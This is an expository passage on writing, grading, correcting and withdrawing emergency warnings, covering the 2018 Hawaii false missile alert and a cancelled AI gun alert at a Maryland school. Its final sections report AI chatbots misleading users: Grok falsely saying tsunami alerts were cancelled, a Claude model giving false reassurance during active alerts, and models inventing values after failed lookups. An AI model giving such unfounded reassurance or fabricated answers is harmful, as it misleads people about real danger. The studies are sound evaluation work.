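LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested whether ordinary people can use probabilities, which many forecasters have assumed they cannot. In one experiment, 150 volunteers played the manager of a road-salting company. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $6,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17 percent. All the volunteers saw a temperature forecast, and some also saw advice or the chance of freezing. The table shows how much more each group lost per night, on average, than someone who always made the best choice.

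| Added to the temperature forecast | Avoidable loss per night | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.21 |
| Chance of freezing as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Chance of freezing as days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

Giving the probability in either form led to better decisions and more trust than giving the temperature alone. The difference between the two forms was small enough to be due to chance, and so was the advantage of percentages over advice.

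These volunteers saw fairly accurate forecasts first, then inaccurate ones. For another group, which saw the inaccurate forecasts first, probabilities made no reliable difference to decisions or trust. An agency that has already made several bad mistakes may therefore gain less by starting to publish probabilities.

Public warnings normally include an instruction, so it matters more whether a probability helps people who already have advice. LeClerc and Joslyn's false alarm experiment, described in the previous section, also tested this. When people were advised to salt at a 20 percent chance of freezing, adding the probability reduced the avoidable loss from about $130 a night to $71. People also followed the advice more closely, whereas raising the threshold to 30 percent had not had that effect. Their trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, though that difference could be due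 to chance.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game with the same kind of costs and losses. Probabilities persuaded more players to take protective action than flat recommendations did, because the recommendations conveyed false certainty, which made them more vulnerable to the cry wolf effect. Giving both captured most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the probabilities led to the recommendation did not seem to work as a substitute for giving the numbers.

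But these results may not hold at the low probabilities at which authorities often have to warn. When the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 percent, LeClerc's volunteers should have salted, but those who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not. Some volunteers named the probability at which they had salted. Their answers averaged 31 percent among those shown percentages and 27 percent among those shown days out of 100. Only two of the volunteers who received no advice described anything like weighing the cost against the loss.

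An evacuation order can be justified by a 5 or 10 percent chance of disaster, but many readers would probably dismiss a number that low. A sender who includes the number should put the instruction beside it and explain why such a small chance is enough, for example by writing "There is a 1 in 10 chance that the dam will fail tonight. If it does, there will be no time to escape." Participants in these experiments risked losing no more than a small cash prize, so this wording needs testing on people who are thinking about their own homes.

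Probabilities can also show differences in risk within the warned area. Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, point out that American tornado warnings mark places only as inside or outside a boundary, which implies that everyone inside faces the same risk. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared this format with five that included probabilities, two of which also used colors. People understood the likelihood of a tornado better with the probabilities. Someone at the edge of the area might then decide not to shelter, which is reasonable only if the forecast is precise enough to distinguish the risk at the edge from the risk at the center.

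Sometimes there is no probability to give. In *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, Lawson (2026) contrasts a coin flipped a hundred times with a match between two obscure teams that have never met. A forecaster might call both 50:50, but only the coin's odds rest on evidence. A language model can produce a percentage even for a dam it knows nothing about. Unless data or an expert's judgment supports a figure, the model should leave it out and write that nobody yet knows how likely the danger is.

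### Watches, warnings and other grades

Many agencies express likelihood through grades instead of numbers. In the United States, a tornado watch means that conditions favor tornadoes and people should prepare, while a warning means that a tornado is imminent or already happening and people should shelter. If an authority has only a single yes-or-no alert, sending it early will make many people shelter unnecessarily, but waiting until the danger is clearer will leave too little time for people who need longer to get ready. With two grades, a nursing home can start preparing its residents during the watch while people who need less time continue their normal activities.

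The benefit depends on people knowing what the grades mean. Some people evacuate during a tsunami watch, as in the earlier example of an Alaskan earthquake, although a watch only means they should pay attention. The names can also be unhelpful. For example, readers can't tell from ordinary English that "moderate" is worse than "enhanced" in the US outlook for severe thunderstorms, which has five grades that Lawson lists from lowest to highest as marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high.

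Words for likelihood cause similar problems. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that when people read terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" in climate reports without numbers, they gave estimates closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. "Very unlikely" can therefore sound too alarming and "very likely" not alarming enough.

Telling people that a forecaster has low confidence can lead some of them to take more risk. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* tested how such a statement changed people's decisions about cold-weather forecasts. Depending on how spread out the forecast was, between 32 and 41 percent of participants took more risk than they had without the statement. The rest became more cautious or barely changed. Some people may take "low confidence" to mean that the danger is probably exaggerated, and others that it could be worse than predicted.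 Because the phrase can have opposite effects on different readers, it is a poor choice for a warning even when it is accurate.

The evidence suggests that the sender should attach an action to each grade, such as "get ready to leave" or "leave now", so that people who have forgotten what a watch is still know what to do. It does not show that a single alert is better than a graded one. Chatbots that relay official messages need to keep the grade intact, because paraphrasing "tsunami watch" as "tsunami warning" could send a family onto a crowded road for no reason.

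### One message written three ways

The following case and its three messages are invented. At 9:35 p.m., two people near a chemical plant in the fictional Dale County call 911 about a sharp smell and stinging eyes. The plant's night supervisor is not answering the phone. A fire crew with gas detectors is 15 minutes away, and the wind is light and keeps changing direction. The county decides to issue a warning now and asks a language model to draft it in at most 360 characters.

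An overconfident draft might look like this:

> Dale County Emergency Management: A toxic AMMONIA RELEASE has occurred at the Mill Road plant. The cloud is moving east and will reach Oak Street by 9:50 PM. Exposure can cause death. EVACUATE the area east of the plant NOW. Homes west of the plant are not in danger.

The warning is clear and urgent, and it includes all five items. But nobody has identified the gas, seen a cloud or confirmed a leak. The evacuation order could send people outdoors into the gas. The last sentence is false reassurance, and it could do the most harm if the wind turned.

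A draft can also be so cautious that nobody can use it:

> Dale County Emergency Management: We have unconfirmed reports of an odor that may be connected to the Mill Road plant. Some residents could be at risk. Officials are investigating. You may wish to take precautions. We may send more information.

Every sentence here is true, but a resident could not tell from them whether they live in the affected area, what precautions to take or how long to wait for news. Many would call 911 to ask, tying up lines the county needs for new reports.

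A sound provisional warning takes up 338 characters:

> Dale County Emergency Management: Possible CHEMICAL RELEASE at the Mill Road plant. Callers report a sharp smell and stinging eyes. Leak not confirmed; chemical unknown. If you are between River Road and Oak Street, GO INSIDE NOW. Close doors and windows. Turn off fans, heating and air conditioning. Stay inside. Next update by 10:00 PM.

Uncertainty appears only in the description of the event, not in the instructions. River Road and Oak Street lie on opposite sides of the plant, so the warning area allows for a change in the wind. The message gives no percentage because nobody has a basis for one. It includes a promise of an update by 10:00, even if the crew has found nothing by then, so that residents will not take silence to mean they can go out.

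Going indoors is a good first instruction because it is quick, easy and helps against most gases that might be in the air, but it would be the wrong one if a tank were about to explode. If the plant were known to store explosives, the county might have to order people away from the nearest streets before confirming anything.

An official might still hesitate to send this message because the original federal guidelines, which *The Warning Lexicon* followed in choosing most of its hazards, reserved Wireless Emergency Alerts for events that had already occurred or were at least 50 percent likely. A release coded as Possible or Unknown in the certainty field does not meet that standard. Under the formula for the warning threshold, 50 percent makes sense only if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. With a toxic gas, a miss plainly does more. The Federal Emergency Management Agency later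 allowed "public safety" messages about less immediate dangers, and Sutton and colleagues note that no federal policy dictates when an authority may use the system. A county that wants to send provisional warnings should settle with its lawyers beforehand which type of alert to use.

### Whether people trust a warning written by AI

Residents of Dale County would not know that a language model had drafted the message, and they might react differently if they did.

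Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* describes a project that University of Texas at Austin researchers carried out for the city. In February 2025, they ran emergency-preparedness ads on Facebook, some written by AI and some by people. The AI-written ads caused more concern and viewers often found them more credible, while the human-written ads made people feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, argued that the extra concern could be useful because people who feel safe may not bother to prepare.

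The article gives no figures, so the differences may be small. It also does not report whether viewers knew which ads AI had written. If they did not, the result shows how people react to AI's writing style, but not how they react to knowing that AI is the author. People can also read an ad about preparing for cold weather at leisure, unlike an order to go indoors immediately.

Labeling a text as AI-written can change how people judge it. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages (2024)* found no such effect for text messages, but it describes an earlier experiment in which people trusted an email less when they were told AI was more involved in writing it. In another experiment, on the profiles of Airbnb hosts, trust in AI-written profiles fell only when readers saw them mixed with profiles labeled as human. When every profile had an AI label, people trusted them about as much as when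 every profile had a human one. If alerts work the same way, a county that labels its AI-drafted messages could lose trust because neighboring counties don't label theirs.

Leaving out the AI label does not prevent distrust. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), most people cannot reliably tell AI-written text from human writing, but they trust a message less if they suspect that AI was involved. They often base this suspicion on poor clues such as wordiness.

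Labels fare better in research on emergencies. In a survey in the United States and Britain, reported in Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises*, people trusted crisis messages more when the sender disclosed the use of AI, especially if the message also mentioned human oversight. Some people may even prefer warnings that come from AI. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested labels that warned 2,049 people about false information online. Labels attributed to AI worked slightly better overall than those attributed to fact-checkers, other users or the platform, and the advantage was clearest among people who distrusted news organizations. This result may not apply to emergency alerts, which people need to believe and act on, because Horne's labels were meant to make people doubt what they read.

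*To run or not to run*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes the kind of experiment that would be most relevant here. It would show 420 people in a disaster-prone community the same evacuation alert, attributed to AI for some and to a human for others. Half of the alerts would give the wrong shelter address. The researchers expected people to find AI alerts less credible and to be less forgiving of AI's mistakes, but the abstract contains no results.

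People who favor labels argue that the public has a right to know who wrote a message their lives may depend on, and that finding out later would damage trust more. Opponents can answer that a label may mislead. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions (2026)* cites Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that readers doubted headlines labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a human, because they assumed AI had done everything. A resident who sees "written by AI" on the Dale County alert might conclude that no official had decided anything.

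A fuller label such as "Drafted with AI, checked by county staff." would avoid that, but its 41 characters would push the Dale County alert over the limit, so the county would have to drop part of the instructions. When an official has checked and sent the alert, it seems better to name the county as the source and disclose the use of AI on the linked web page. The county is responsible for the message either way, and knowing what software drafted it would not help anyone decide whether to close the windows.

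This argument holds only if someone checked the alert. If software wrote and sent it without anyone reading it, the county's name alone could mislead readers into thinking a person had reviewed it. A few words such as "automatic alert" would then be worth the space.

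## Correcting or cancelling a warning

In its alert, the fictional Dale County promised an update by 10:00 p.m. That update could be one of four kinds of message, depending on what the county's fire crew finds.

| Message | What it means | When Dale County would send it |
|---|---|---|
| Update | The warning still applies, but some facts have changed | The crew detects ammonia drifting east, so the county names the gas and warns more streets |
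| Cancellation | The sender withdraws the earlier message | The county wants to stop the alert from reaching any more phones |
| All-clear | People can stop protecting themselves | The crew tests the air and finds no gas |
| Admission of error | The sender made a mistake | Someone picked the wrong plant from a menu |

A warning can be the right decision even if it turns out to be a false alarm. If the crew finds no gas, the warning was still right on the evidence available at 9:35. The county should give residents an all-clear, but it doesn't need to admit to a mistake. An authority that apologized for every false alarm as a mistake would teach its staff to wait for certainty before warning the public.

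Admitting that a warning was an error does not mean that people are safe. When Washington State sounded its tsunami sirens by mistake in November 2026, the warning center did not rule out a threat to the state until 7:43 p.m. If officials had noticed their mistake at 7:20, they could have announced that the sirens were an error and that Washington was under no warning, but they could not yet have promised that no wave was coming.

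### How a cancellation finds the original alert

In the Common Alerting Protocol, the usual data format for alerts, every message has its own identifier. A message that updates or cancels an earlier one lists the earlier message's sender, identifier and time sent in a "references" field, so that software holding the original can match the two. OASIS, which publishes the format, says that when a false alarm is cancelled, telephone systems that are still dialing should stop, broadcasters should air the cancellation, and highway signs should return to normal.

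*CAP Cancel question* (Ham, 2019) explains that the effect of cancelling an alert on the American network depended on the medium. Ham was a systems architect working under contract for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). On mobile networks, a cancellation stopped the alert from reaching phones that had not yet received it. On television and radio it had almost no effect, because stations rarely repeat an alert and a cancellation does not create a new broadcast. Developers of apps and websites that used the public feed of alerts had to decide how to interpret a cancellation.

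An all-clear needs a different code, AllClear, which goes in the part of the message that recommends an action. OASIS added it only in version 1.2, and until then many senders also used cancellations to give the all-clear. In 2014 the OASIS committee in charge of the format noted that a cancellation is "more akin to Revoke" and that somebody needed to clarify how the two codes relate. The format has no code for admitting a mistake. Receiving systems use its Error message type to reject messages they cannot accept.

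Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for agencies that publish alerts, ranks simply cancelling an alert as the least preferred way to end it. The guide instead recommends setting an expiry time from the start or sending an update with the all-clear code.

All of this works only between systems that hold the original data. A screenshot, a neighbor's text, a radio presenter's summary or a chatbot's paraphrase carries no identifier that software can match. These copies keep circulating after the authority cancels the alert, and the only way to counter them is to reach the people who have seen or heard them.

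### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 shows what happens when an agency cancels an alert without correcting it. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) sets out the sequence of events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American alerting systems.

The night supervisor at the state's emergency agency decided to run an unannounced missile drill during the 8:00 a.m. change of shift. The day supervisor misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the incoming officers, posing as the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it included the words "this is not a drill" in between.

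One officer later said in a written statement that he had heard the second phrase but not the first. He chose the live missile alert from a menu that also listed the test alerts. The confirmation prompt had the same wording for live alerts and tests, and he clicked yes. His colleagues in the room knew it was a drill. A minute later, his own phone sounded the alert.

| Time | Minutes | What the agency did |
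|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:09 | 2 | Discovered the mistake and told the governor |
| 8:09 to 8:27 | 18 | Told the military and police, canceled retransmission, phoned counties and broadcasters, posted on social media |
| 8:27 to 8:31 | 4 | Discussed sending a correction to phones, and agreed with FEMA which event code to use |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | 14 | Created the correction and sent it |

The agency's director told Pacific Command at 8:10 that there was no missile, which the military already knew, so lack of evidence does not explain any of this delay. The cancellation sent at 8:12 instructed equipment to stop passing the alert on, but it generated no all-clear, and the warning stayed on every phone that had displayed it. The public first received an authoritative correction at 8:20, in a social media post. The governor repeated it at 8:24 and later explained that he had not known his Twitter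 password.

In *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, a review for the governor, Hara (2018) blames the delay mainly on the lack of any system for responding to a false alert. Staff had to create an event code for the correction during the confusion. The missile checklist had no step for telling the agency's press officer. The agency's website received more than 40,000 hits in three minutes, and its servers crashed five minutes later.

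Hara also found that key officials could not reach one another because the mobile networks were saturated. The FCC's final report, which NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* quotes at length, did not find that congestion had kept the state agency from reaching local authorities or FEMA. No one at the state agency reported using the priority phone service for such emergencies. The missing correction message therefore seems to explain the delay better than network congestion does.

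The agency has since written a template for correcting false alerts. A language model could also have drafted the text in seconds, but staff did not meet to discuss sending a correction to phones until 8:27. A tool that drafted text only on request would have saved at most the final 14 minutes. Software that offered a correction as soon as someone pressed cancel could have saved most of the half hour after the cancellation.

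### How people reacted

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before that morning's correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, shared it, asked whether it was real and described their fear. Afterward, people still expressed fear, but they also blamed the agency, often for taking so long to correct the alert, or asked how anyone could trust the next one. The researchers sorted the tweets into themes but did not report how common each theme was.

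A larger analysis covered 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. According to UC Irvine (2019), anxiety in the posts rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes until the official correction, and for some people it stayed high for at least two days. If those increases compound, the delay added about 9 percent to the anxiety the alert itself had caused. A faster correction would have helped but would not have undone the initial shock. Some people also doubted the corrective tweets, which is understandable because the warning had come through the state's official alarm system and the correction came through Twitter.

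Most people surveyed by disaster researchers looked for confirmation of the missile alert instead of taking shelter at once, as people usually do after a warning. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that 16 percent of respondents saw and shared a tweet from Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, that called the alert a mistake. Respondents expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings, so the loss of trust may have been partly limited to the type of alert that failed. These answers describe trust, not behavior, and the evidence on how false alarms affect later behavior is weaker and more mixed, as described in an earlier section.

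The United Arab Emirates had a similar false alarm on 26 June 2026. The National's *Friday afternoon safety alerts due to 'technical malfunction', authorities say* (2026) reports three messages from the Ministry of Interior to people in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. According to Lacsina, in *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*, the national emergency authority apologized, blamed a technical fault in its early warning system, and said it had identified the problem shortly afterward. It also asked residents to keep following official channels, which was sensible because the country's air defenses had recently been intercepting missiles and drones. Lacsina gives no times for the alerts or the correction, so we can't tell from this account whether the UAE corrected its error faster than Hawaii did.

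### The canceled alert at Kenwood High School

In Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers of an AI system's alert made the right decision within two minutes, and armed police came anyway. On the evening of 20 October 2025, weapon-detection software from the company Omnilert flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times:

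- 7:04 p.m.: the software sent an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two school safety officials and a member of the police department's staff looked at the image and canceled the alert.
- 7:17: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- 7:23: the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

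Police drew their guns on the student, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video and enlarged the picture. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, whose findings the Banner quotes, found that zooming in on a phone screen could make a user overlook the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

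The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, while an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag of chips and other problems with the image. The popular account, that an AI mistook the bag for a gun, may therefore be slightly off. A better detector might have avoided the alert, but the police came because of how people handled the alert afterward.

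Four students later sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, they allege that at least six patrol cars came, that officers handcuffed and searched them without explaining what they were suspected of, and that none of the officers who knew about the cancellation intervened. These allegations are not findings of the inspector general.

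Ten of the 15 people who received the original alert worked for the police department. But the officers who drove to the school were responding to a phone call, and nothing linked that call to the alert. To a dispatcher, it would have sounded like a new report from a school, but it repeated an alert that reviewers had already dismissed. If the caller had given an alert number and the precinct had looked it up, someone would have seen that the alert was no longer active.

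The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The app would help most if a cancellation changed the alert itself, for example by covering its picture with the word "canceled".

### What people go on believing

A claim can keep affecting how people think even after everyone has seen it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), volunteers read short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many volunteers still relied on the flammable materials when they answered questions about the fire. The correction worked better when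 it gave another cause for the fire.

Estimates of how much misinformation still affects beliefs after a correction vary widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 people and found that corrections had a large effect, but that misinformation still shifted beliefs by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations afterward. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two analyses used different sets of experiments, and the true figure for any one kind of message could be anywhere in that range.

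Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections are weaker when the original claim came from a credible source, when people heard it several times, and when time passed before the correction. The first two conditions apply to an official warning that arrives by phone, radio and siren. Corrections are stronger when they come from the source of the original claim, so a correction from the agency that sent the warning should work better than one from a newspaper or a chatbot.

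Correcting a false detail quickly may not stop people from relying on it. Johnson and Seifert's volunteers relied on it just as much when the correction came immediately as when it came later, although the larger analysis found that delay does matter. But the volunteers were reading a story about a warehouse, and they had no way to check what was in the closet and no reason to care. People hiding from a missile are desperate for news and will soon notice that there has been no explosion, so I doubt many people in Hawaii went on believing in the missile.

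The leftover effect is more likely to concern details that nothing ever disproves. Residents of Dale County might still think the Mill Road plant tends to leak, even after reading that the air was clean. Everyone in the experiments read the correction, but in Hawaii and Baltimore County most of the harm came before people had seen one. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to wording a correction than to predicting how well it will work.

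### Telling people it is over when it is not

A mistaken all-clear can do more harm than a slow one. On 29 July 2025, a powerful earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami alerts across the Pacific. According to Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gave users false information that authorities had canceled the alerts. Beaty mentions this in a single sentence and doesn't report how many users were affected or what they did next, so the account is evidence that the error happened but not of how much damage it caused.

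Authorities rarely end an alert everywhere at once, so a chatbot can easily apply an all-clear to the wrong place. After the November 2026 earthquake, the warning center gave Washington the all-clear while its warning for the Aleutian Islands remained in force. A chatbot that repeated the all-clear without the place name could have sent someone in Alaska back to the harbor.

A chatbot should treat an alert as active until it finds a message from the issuing authority that ends that alert for the user's location. Failing to find the alert is not enough, because Google advises agencies to remove old alerts from their feeds after a day or two, and an alert can also expire if nobody renews it. If the chatbot can't find a message ending the alert, it can give the time of the last message it found and tell the user to keep following the alert's instructions.

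### How sure to be before withdrawing a warning

The threshold for issuing a warning also applies to withdrawing it. At the 4.8 percent threshold used in earlier examples, an authority can issue a warning when there is a 1-in-20 chance that the danger is real, but should withdraw it only when more than 95 percent sure that there is no danger.

After an evacuation, the authority should usually be even more certain before it withdraws the warning. People have already lost sleep and sat in traffic, so keeping them away for another hour adds only a little harm. A mistaken all-clear may also be worse than saying nothing, because it can bring back people who would otherwise have stayed away out of caution. The table uses invented figures to compare withdrawing a warning now with waiting for one more piece of evidence.

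| Situation | Harm from waiting if there is no danger | Harm from withdrawing if the danger is real | Withdraw below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast already evacuated, sea-level reading due in an hour | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same, but an all-clear would draw more people to the shore | 0.1 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Armed police on their way to a student | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Tsunami centers already do roughly what the first two rows describe. In an example that Google reproduces, the warning center sent its first message three minutes after an earthquake off Alaska on 5 January 2013 and canceled the warning almost two hours later. The cancellation message said such messages are sent only when sea-level data show no destructive wave or when the waves have subsided. It also told people to stay out of the hazard zone until local officials said they could return.

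A gap between the two thresholds also helps avoid repeated reversals. If the estimated danger fluctuates between 4 and 6 percent, an authority with a single threshold of 4.8 percent would keep sending people home and calling them back.

The last row of the table supports the opposite conclusion, because sending armed officers toward a teenager is itself dangerous. Fewer than 1 percent of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County had required a call to the police, so even an unreviewed alert was probably below that row's threshold. An alert that three people had examined and dismissed was far below it.

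These thresholds apply to warnings based on some evidence of danger, not to warnings sent by mistake. By 8:09 a.m., the staff in Hawaii knew that the only sign of a missile had come from their own drill, so a missile was no more likely than on any other morning. They had enough proof of the mistake to cancel the warning without also checking for a missile. The exception is a mistake that coincides with a real, unresolved threat, as in Washington, where officials could retract the sirens before they could give an all-clear.

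### A procedure for corrections

Once an authority is sure enough, it should cancel the alert and immediately send a new message to the people who received the alert. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate hearing that corrections must go out over the same systems as the false alert, as well as any others available. A social media post can go out first if it is quicker, but it will miss many of the people whose phones woke them.

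Some channels make it difficult to correct a warning. A siren can't convey that the warning was wrong, so everyone in earshot needs a phone message or a loudspeaker announcement. A chatbot may have no way to contact someone who has closed the conversation, so when it passes on a warning, it should tell the person where a correction would appear and when to check for one.

The correction should identify the original alert by its time and subject, so that people can match it to a screenshot a friend has sent them. It should also include what was wrong and, if the authority knows it, the real explanation. If nobody knows the cause yet, the authority should send the correction anyway and explain later. Hawaii could have announced at 8:12 that there was no missile, before working out how the mistake had happened.

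People also need to know what to do now, which is not always to go back to normal. They may need to stay off a jammed road or wait for the fire department before going home. If Dale County's crew found clean air and a burned-out motor, its all-clear could fit into 306 characters:

> Dale County Emergency Management: ALL CLEAR for the area between River Road and Oak Street. Fire crews tested the air and found no chemical leak at the Mill Road plant. The smell came from a burned-out pump motor. The 9:40 PM alert has ended. You can go outside and open windows. If you feel ill, call 911.

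The message contains no apology because the county had good reason to warn. If someone had selected the wrong plant, the message would need to include the words "We sent this alert by mistake." A language model can draft both versions while officials are still approving the warning, leaving blanks for the facts that only the crew can supply.

The sender also has to check that responders have received the correction, because they may be acting on the warning with sirens on and weapons drawn. In the Common Alerting Protocol, a receiving system confirms that it has accepted a message by sending back an "Ack". Software could list everyone who received the original alert and flag anyone who has not acknowledged its cancellation. With such software, the safety office at Kenwood High School would have had 11 minutes to phone the principal before the principal called for the police. The acknowledgment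 has to come from a person who has read the cancellation. An automatic receipt would not have been enough at Kenwood, because the cancellation reached the principal's phone. A dispatcher should also check an alert's current status before sending anyone.

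## How current AI models behave when they cannot be sure

When someone asks a chatbot whether they are in danger, the model often lacks the information it needs to answer. It may have no access to official alerts, its search may fail or return an old page, or the reports it finds may contradict one another. Researchers tested all of these situations in 2026, though often on models much less capable than the best available.

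### Answering without the alerts

The independent researcher Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen tested a weather assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. A version with no access to official alerts stated that there were none, although the National Weather Service had issued two. Fadurudeen then wrote *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* to measure how often this happens.

Fadurudeen built an assistant that looks up the weather and any alerts for a place and passes them to a Claude model. The model fills in a form with the main concern, a severity (none, minor, moderate, severe or extreme) and steps to take. For the study, a program recorded real alerts and weather in 67 cities over four days in October 2026, and Fadurudeen turned the records into 117 cases. Of these, 69 had an active alert, 32 were in American cities with no alert, and 16 were in other countries, which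 the weather service does not cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every case under five conditions.

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any severity above "none" with no alert | Moderate or worse with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the product's own detailed prompt | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and a neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Neutral prompt, no alerts | 26 of 69 | 96.9% | 46.9% |
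| The same, plus an instruction to disclose that it could not see alerts | 31 of 69 | 100% | 46.9% |
| Only a question about how to prepare in that place | 0 of 69, but no guidance | Not rated | Not rated |

While an alert was in force, the model described calm conditions or wrote that there was no immediate threat. It never wrote that no alert existed, which it had done in Tucson. When given a neutral prompt and no alerts, it dealt properly with the actual hazard in only 17 of the 69 cases. Of the other 52 cases, it gave false reassurance in 26, addressed a different hazard in 19 and played down the danger in seven.

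When the model received only the user's question, it asked every time what the user was preparing for. That avoids false reassurance, but a clarifying question is not enough for someone with water coming under the door.

The instruction to disclose did not solve the problem. Only 12 of the 69 answers disclosed that the model could not see alerts, and some of those may also have been reassuring, because Fadurudeen counted answers that did both only as disclosures. The rise from 26 to 31 cases could easily be due to chance, since the paired answers are consistent with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 21. An automated search for key phrases had suggested a large improvement, but it missed most of the cases Fadurudeen found by reading the answers.

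Fadurudeen labeled all the answers alone, and wrote the final categories after a first pass had found six cases of false reassurance in the full product. Under the new categories there were none, because those six answers had mentioned the alert and either played it down or handled it correctly. The distinction is reasonable, but a second reader with no stake in the product might have drawn it differently. Even if the correct count is zero in 66, the underlying rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

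None of the recorded alerts was extreme, and only nine were severe. The computer that recorded them was asleep for 77 percent of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes and flash floods. The study tested one model, which was not the strongest of its time. No model can report an alert it never receives, but a stronger model's answers might acknowledge this more often, so the figure of 26 in 69 is a poor guide to other systems.

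### Alarms on quiet days

Access to alerts prevented false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt the model still reported some danger in 28 of the 32 cases with no alert. It rated 27 of these "minor", which is unlikely to make anyone flee. The model without access to alerts did much worse, rating 15 of the same 32 cases "moderate".

A model with access to only the season and the current weather could give the same answer on a quiet day and during an alert. If that answer reported a "minor" concern but no immediate threat, it would count as a false alarm on the quiet day and as false reassurance during the alert.

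The product's prompt includes an instruction to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding only that instruction to the neutral prompt cut the share of quiet cases to which the model assigned any severity from 87.5 to 31.3 percent. Removing it from the product's prompt made little difference, and the model then raised an alarm in only one of the 32 cases. Something else in the longer prompt must have a similar effect, but Fadurudeen has not identified it.

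The alert data was another cause of false alarms. An early version of the cases included ten tsunami warnings that all turned out to be tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model had identified one as a test. The product did not check each alert's status field, so it could have presented a test to a user as a real warning. A single line of code to check that field would prevent this more reliably than even a capable model.

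### "No alert found" and "alerts not checked"

Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish between finding no alert and not having checked. The product already does this for places outside the United States, where it passes the model a no-coverage notice instead of an empty list.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people who ask a chatbot whether they are in danger are under an official warning, and that a live check finds 99 percent of warnings. If the chatbot runs the check and finds none, the chance that the person is under a warning falls to about 0.1 percent. If it never runs the check, the chance is still 10 percent. A chatbot that writes "There are no alerts for your area" in both cases gives the same reassurance to people whose risks differ by a factor of about 90.

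Even when a chatbot can check official alerts, it learns only what the authorities have issued so far. At 3:00 a.m. on the night of the Eaton Fire, a chatbot with perfect access to alerts would have found no evacuation order for west Altadena, although buildings there had been burning for two hours. An honest answer might have been "I checked at 3:00 and found no evacuation order for your street. If you can see flames or thick smoke, leave now without waiting for one."

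The form in Fadurudeen's study had no place for an answer like "alerts not checked". The model had to choose a severity from "none" to "extreme" even when it had no alert data, whereas the Common Alerting Protocol lets a sender code severity as Unknown. This may partly explain why the instruction to disclose worked so poorly. Fadurudeen did not test a form with an "unknown" option, but experiments on failed lookups suggest it would help.

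### When a lookup fails

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model look up facts such as a bank balance, a flight's status or a sensor reading, and made every lookup fail. They counted how often the model gave a value it could not have known or made up a reason for not answering. In their main prompt, they told the model to base its answer on what the lookup returned.

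| What the lookup returned | Share of unfounded answers |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but out-of-date or expired data | 18.6% |
| "OK", but with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

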